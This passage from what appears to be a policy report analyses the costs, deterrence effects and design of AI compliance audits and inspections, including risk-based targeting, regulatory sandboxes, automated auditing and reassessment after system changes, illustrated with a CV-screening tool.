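Many of these costs hardly depend on how much a company sells. Take Renda and colleagues' lower estimate for setting up a quality management system and getting one product assessed, and spread it over two firms' yearly revenue:

| | Revenue of €1 million | Revenue of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of €193,000 | 19.3% | 0.019% |
| Later yearly cost of €71,400 | 7.1% | 0.007% |

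The small firm would spend nearly a fifth of a year's revenue, while the large firm would spend only 0.19% even if its system cost ten times as much.

The table somewhat overstates the small firm's burden, because the €193,000 is for a company with 100 employees. Renda and colleagues assume that half of the set-up and initial audit costs depends on the number of staff and the other half is fixed. On that basis, a ten-person firm would pay at least €177,000 in its first year, including running costs, compared with €264,000 for the 100-person firm. The smaller firm would still pay at least two-thirds as much, largely because both firms need someone to look after the system.

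Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. In the standard cost model, a firm that leaves the market lowers the total cost because it no longer has to comply. But its customers lose a product, and the remaining vendors face less competition. The total can therefore be low even when small firms are seriously harmed.

### What the money buys

The main benefit of a check is the harm it prevents. Suppose that one CV tool in ten breaks the rule, that an assessment catches 80% of the faulty ones, and that vendors repair every fault it finds. The assessment then prevents harm in 8% of cases. At €23,000 each, assessments are worth the money if the average faulty tool would have done more than €287,500 of damage, before counting the cost of repairs or of wrongly failing good tools. A tool that unfairly denied 58 people a job worth €5,000 to each of them would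 exceed that threshold. Society arguably lost less than the rejected applicants did, because other people got those jobs, but the law still treats discrimination as a wrong, which a calculation of total income doesn't capture.

The Gujarat trial provides rare evidence of actual benefits. Because the researchers measured pollution, they could tentatively estimate that the benefits were more than five times the cost of the reform. California's privacy agency forecast much larger benefits from its draft rules, rising from $1.5 billion in 2027 to about $66 billion in 2036, mainly from avoided cybercrime. That more than fortyfold increase depends heavily on the agency's assumptions, and nobody can test the forecast until companies have completed the audits.

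Buyers may also save money if they accept one trustworthy assessment instead of each making their own. If each employer would otherwise spend 20 hours at €32 an hour examining the CV tool, a €23,000 assessment pays for itself once 36 employers rely on it. Governments could create similar savings by accepting a certificate when they buy software. However, a vendor that wins a contract because it has a certificate takes that sale from a rival, so the extra sales are not a net benefit to society. The Commission expected the AI Act to increase trust and therefore demand for AI, but did not estimate by how much.

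Insurers could reward a good audit with a lower premium. If a vendor pays €100,000 a year for liability cover, a 10% discount would save it €10,000 in the first year, less than half the cost of a €23,000 assessment. To justify that discount, an insurer would need to know that audited systems lead to fewer or smaller claims, but AI liability insurance is too new to have a long claims record.

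## Deciding whom to check, how deeply and how often

Assessing every CV-screening tool every year would be expensive. A regulator can spend less by checking only some tools, accepting existing evidence or automating part of the work. Each method misses some violations, and the number depends partly on whether companies expect to be caught.

### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money gains by complying if

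*i* × *d* × *P* > *S*,

where *i* is the chance of an inspection, *d* is the chance that an inspection detects the violation, *P* is the penalty and *S* is what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose that breaking the rule saves $2 million:

| Penalty | Combined chance of inspection and detection needed | Inspection rate needed if inspectors catch 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
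| $3 million | 67% | 83% |
| $30 million | 6.7% | 8.3% |

Raising fines requires no extra inspectors, but a fine can't deter a company beyond what it is able to pay, and a legal ceiling may also keep the fine low. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay $30 million. Under the AI Act, a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million faces a fine of at most €600,000 for most breaches. If it saves €193,000 by not setting up and certifying a quality management system, the fine deters it only if there is a more than 32% chance that an inspection will take place and detect the breach.

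Higher penalties can also reduce inspections. *Inspection games*, a branch of game theory, treat inspecting as costly for the inspector. When the fine goes up, fewer inspections are enough to deter companies, so the inspector inspects less, and in equilibrium companies break the rule as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, although offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. A legislature that raises a fine should therefore also set a minimum number of inspections.

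The formula leaves out reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds it to the penalty in an example with Indian figures. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to its reputation is worth another 1 billion. The company complies if the chance of a breach that leads to punishment is above 2.9%, compared with 4% for the fine alone. Publicity can also influence companies that no inspector has visited. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued about violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve other workplaces' compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have feared the reaction of their workers, who know their own workplace's dangers. Rejected job applicants know much less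 about the software that rejected them, so publicity about a CV tool would have to work mainly through the employers who buy it.

Deterrence weakens when inspectors wrongly fail compliant systems, because complying no longer fully protects a company from the penalty. If inspectors fail a share *f* of compliant systems, the condition for deterrence becomes *i* × (*d* − *f*) × *P* > *S*. With a $30 million penalty and an 80% detection rate, a false-fail rate of 5% raises the necessary inspection rate only from 8.3% to 8.9%, but a false-fail rate of 50% raises it to 22%.

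A penalty can't deter a vendor that doesn't know its tool is rejecting older applicants, but an inspection can find the fault. A very high fine may discourage the vendor from looking for it, so it makes sense to reduce fines for companies that report and repair their own mistakes.

### Risk tiers and size thresholds

The simplest way to save money is not to assess low-risk systems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems account for 80% of the expected harm. At €23,000 per assessment, assessing only those 100 costs €2.3 million, compared with €23 million for assessing all 1,000, but the systems that account for the other 20% of the expected harm go unchecked. This is a good bargain if the regulator can identify those 100 systems.

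The AI Act sorts systems mostly by use, which is a reasonable guide to harm. Laws on frontier developers sort companies by computing power, revenue or spending. Revenue shows how much a company can afford to pay for an audit, but it is a weaker guide to how much damage the company could do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House, a company that trained a very capable model for $900 million would not need a yearly audit because the threshold is $1 billion. A small firm could also take a powerful model that someone else has published, remove its safeguards and sell the result.

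Thresholds also go out of date. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a fixed limit stops covering it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds, but the office's summary mentions no power to lower them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model that used less. US law would benefit from a similar power. Small firms could stay exempt from routine audits unless a regulator had evidence that their models were dangerous.

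### Random and risk-based inspection

Even within a tier, a regulator can rarely inspect everyone. OSHA and its state partners cover about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them in a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). At an inspection rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter a company that saves $2 million by not complying, even if inspections caught every violation.

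Workplace safety inspections can reduce injuries even when the regulator picks workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared randomly inspected employers with similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, though the margins of error were wide. It found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

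Inspections can prevent more harm when regulators choose their targets well. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that a random OSHA inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to select the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many as that by choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries.

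An experiment in India also favours targeting. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on suspected polluters, so half the plants got less than one visit a year while the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

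An AI regulator would start with even less information, because it has no injury records or chimney smoke to go on and vendors don't have to submit their test results. It could look for warning signs such as a large number of applicants, a recent change of model or missing documents. But relying on what companies report can reward dishonesty. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* explains that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses dangerous ones that under-report injuries. Similarly, a vendor that recorded a failed bias test could attract more inspections than one that never ran the test.

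A regulator should choose most of its targets by risk and some at random. Random inspections catch companies that have learned to avoid the warning signs, and they let the regulator estimate how common violations are. If 3 out of 30 randomly chosen CV-screening tools break the rule, the true share could be from about 2% to 27%. If 30 out of 300 do, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. Few national authorities could test 300 tools, but the 27 EU countries could together test nearly that many if each tested 11. The Commission could then judge whether self-assessment of hiring tools is working.

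### Using the same work more than once

A company that operates in several places may have to prove much the same thing to several authorities. SB 813, as enacted, directs California's Government Operations Agency to reduce this duplication where practicable. The agency can accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, as long as they also satisfy California's requirements.

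When several authorities reuse one audit, they all inherit its mistakes. If two independent audits each catch 80% of violations, together they miss only 4%, while one audit used twice misses 20%. In practice, two auditors often overlook the same things, so a second audit adds less than this. Reuse therefore makes sense when a second audit would only repeat the first, but less so when a missed violation could be catastrophic.

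Laws that look similar may also require different checks. New York's bias audit leaves out age, so it couldn't show that the CV tool treats older applicants fairly. Authorities can avoid this problem by sharing evidence rather than audit conclusions. The vendor would keep one set of test applications, results and logs, and each authority's auditor would assess them against that authority's own criteria.

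Shared guidance and templates save companies the work of interpreting the law from scratch. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations for companies waiting for harmonised standards. It isn't legally binding, and the agency must update it as standards appear and the law changes. Templates also make it easy to copy acceptable-sounding answers, so an inspector should ask for test results that support those answers.

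Online questionnaires tell a company which duties apply to it. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. They tested eight of them on six imaginary systems, including a CV-screening tool, and studied the 48 resulting reports. The reports usually gave a risk category but often didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines most of the duties. Many recommendations only restated the law, and the reports covered data governance and cybersecurity less well than risk classification. Tao and colleagues consider the checkers useful only for early orientation and warn that they could create a false sense of compliance. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so a mistake in its questions could mislead many companies.

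### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it widely. The AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the provider and the authority to agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The provider can later use the authority's exit report as evidence in its conformity assessment. It remains liable for any damage, but authorities will not fine it for breaches of the Act if it followed the plan and their guidance in good faith.

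The CV vendor could use a sandbox to settle what impact ratio and sample size the authority would accept, before spending money on the wrong test. Norway's data protection authority gave similar guidance to the country's welfare agency, NAV, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The authority's 2022 report found that NAV had a legal basis for using such a model to support decisions, but that its legal basis for training the model on people's records was doubtful. That is useful to learn early, though it doesn't show whether the predictions were fair.

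The best-known results on regulatory sandboxes come from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020 found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered it. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but raising capital doesn't show that a firm follows the rules. There is little evidence on whether firms that complete a sandbox go on to break fewer rules. Even if they did, the reason might be that careful firms are more likely to apply.

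Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time because officials work closely with each company. They suit new legal questions whose answers will help many other firms, but only if the authority publishes what it learns. A regulator that has spent months helping to design a product may find it awkward to punish the company later, so different staff should handle enforcement.

### Letting software do part of the audit

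Auditors spend much of their time collecting records and checking them against a list, which software can do cheaply. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns parts of the AI Act into 43 automatic checks that run whenever a company updates its system. Where the law is vague, the company has to declare a number and justify it. For example, it declares how often its system must resist attacks, and the software checks that this figure is above a minimum and that the system meets it.

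Paul and Nandy compared these checks with expert audits of two systems. On an advisory chatbot, the experts took 72 hours and found eight problems. The automated method found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing what the software had flagged. At the €300 to €400 an hour that notified bodies charge, the 54-hour difference would save about €16,000 to €22,000, before the cost of building the checks. The comparison covers only two systems and measures the automated method against the experts' findings, so it can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

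Judging a company's documents is harder to automate than collecting them. For *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for imaginary high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for its likely compliance with one article of the AI Act, and ten AI models did the same. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median human rating on all but 7 extracts.

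Some other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the extracts above the middle human rating and only 2% below it. Asking another model to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but part of the problem is that the human raters agreed only moderately with each other. One extract about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

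More recent assistants answer questions about the law fairly well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act, for a challenge run by the consultancy regenold. The best answered about 90% of the questions fully correctly. A general model with a basic document search did almost as well, and only two of the five specialist products beat all the general ones on the overall score. At 90% accuracy, a vendor that needed 20 correct answers would get them all only about 12% of the time if the errors were independent. The questions also predate the 2026 amendments, so the test doesn't show how well the assistants know the current law.

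Automated checks cost much less than human work. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) estimates that software could check 100,000 financial statements for $4,000 to $5,000 a year, while three auditors cost $127,500 a year to check samples of 500 each quarter. The software estimate excludes the cost of staff to follow up on errors. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent looked for faults in the tasks used to test other AI systems, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. An auditor who relies on a 500-task benchmark could therefore have it checked for about $300.

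People still have to check the software's work. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tried AI agents on audits under IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for securing IT systems. The agents could not fully automate the audits, but they could do some of the data collection and leave the auditor to validate the results.

For a regulator with thousands of files to read, a strict AI reader is safer than a lenient one, because staff can correct a wrong rejection but may never see a wrong pass. Staff should also review a random sample of the passes. Companies will try to game the reader, as Marino and colleagues warn. If the CV vendor can run the same model on its own documentation, it can keep rewriting the text until it passes without changing the tool. Checking some of the claims against the tool's behaviour would make such rewriting less rewarding.

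### How long a result stays valid

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and most AI systems change often. If the vendor updates its CV tool every two weeks, a yearly audit examines about one version in 26. A fault that appears at a random moment will last six months on average before the next audit, and in that time a tool that handles 10,000 applications a month will process 60,000. Yearly audits are easy to plan and enforce, and they work well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

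Repeating the full assessment after every update would cost the vendor about €600,000 a year, at €23,000 per assessment. The AI Act therefore requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider usually decides whether a change qualifies, and it has an obvious incentive to call a change minor. The FRONTIER Act leaves the equivalent definition for frontier models to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the criteria.

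Some apparently minor changes can greatly affect how a system performs. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied looked up its answers in a collection of documents, which its owner rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three of these rebuilds raised the chatbot's rate of false answers from 3.2% to 7.1%. The underlying model hadn't changed, and nobody reassessed the system.

One compromise is to approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the maker expects, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider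 determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The FDA reviews the device maker's plan, but the CV vendor assesses itself, so it would write and approve its own plan. It could describe the planned changes so broadly that almost no change would trigger a new assessment. Guidelines or standards should require each plan to name the type of change, the test and the result that would stop the release.

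Continuous monitoring checks for changes in a system's behaviour without waiting for someone to declare that the system has changed. The European standards body ETSI (2026) published a method for this, called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, software repeatedly measures the live system and collects the evidence automatically. The method is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

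Monitoring still needs enough data. Showing that a measured impact ratio of 0.90 is really above 0.80 takes 1,800 male and 1,800 female applicants. An employer with 200 of each a month would need nine months to collect that many. A vendor that pooled the results of 50 such employers could do it in about a week, if they all agreed to share their data. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

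### Three changes to the CV tool

Suppose the vendor first corrects an error in how the tool reads employment dates. This seemingly minor correction could affect compliance, because the tool may now detect career breaks that it used to miss, and more women than men take them. The vendor has to rerun the bias test to find out. That should cost little with the test applications already stored, so a good change plan would allow such corrections only if the impact ratio stays above a stated level.

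Next, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model the tool is built on, so all its earlier test results come from the old model. Unless the original assessment planned for the replacement, the vendor should treat it as a substantial modification and assess the tool again. A plan that said only "we may upgrade the model" should not be enough, because nobody could have known how the new model would behave.

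Finally, an employer starts using the tool to decide which of its existing staff to dismiss. The software is the same, but its purpose has changed, and tests on job applicants are weak evidence of how it ranks employees. Under the AI Act, an employer that changes the purpose like this takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. It may not realise this, and asking an AI assistant might not help. In one question, Virgolin and colleagues asked assistants about using a high-risk system outside its intended purpose, for something that was not high-risk. The answers failed in 39 of 48 judgements, and even the assistant with the best overall score told the company to keep logs it didn't need.

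| | Corrected date reading | New underlying model | Use for dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly audit | Finds a problem up to a year late | Finds a problem up to a year late | May miss it if the auditor examines only the vendor |
| Reassessment after substantial modification | Depends on the vendor's judgement | Required unless the vendor planned the change or compliance is unaffected | Required, but the employer has to recognise its duty |
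| Change approved in advance | Works well with a stated test | Works only if the plan is specific | Does not apply, because the purpose is new |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects a change in the impact ratio, given enough data | Detects a change in the impact ratio, given enough data | Misses it unless the records show what the tool is for |

The CV tool could have an automatic bias test at every update, a full assessment whenever its model or purpose changes, and occasional random inspections. This combination would probably catch more than a yearly audit and cost less than a full assessment of every version. The vendor should also have to tell the authority when it changes the underlying model, so that inspectors can visit while the old and new versions are both still available to compare.

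Frontier developers need a different trigger for review, since much of the risk they create arises before a product reaches customers. Brundage and colleagues propose a new review after a major release, which is too late if the company already uses the model internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. The assessor should return when a company first gives a much more capable model access to the company's own systems, even if it doesn't plan to sell the model.
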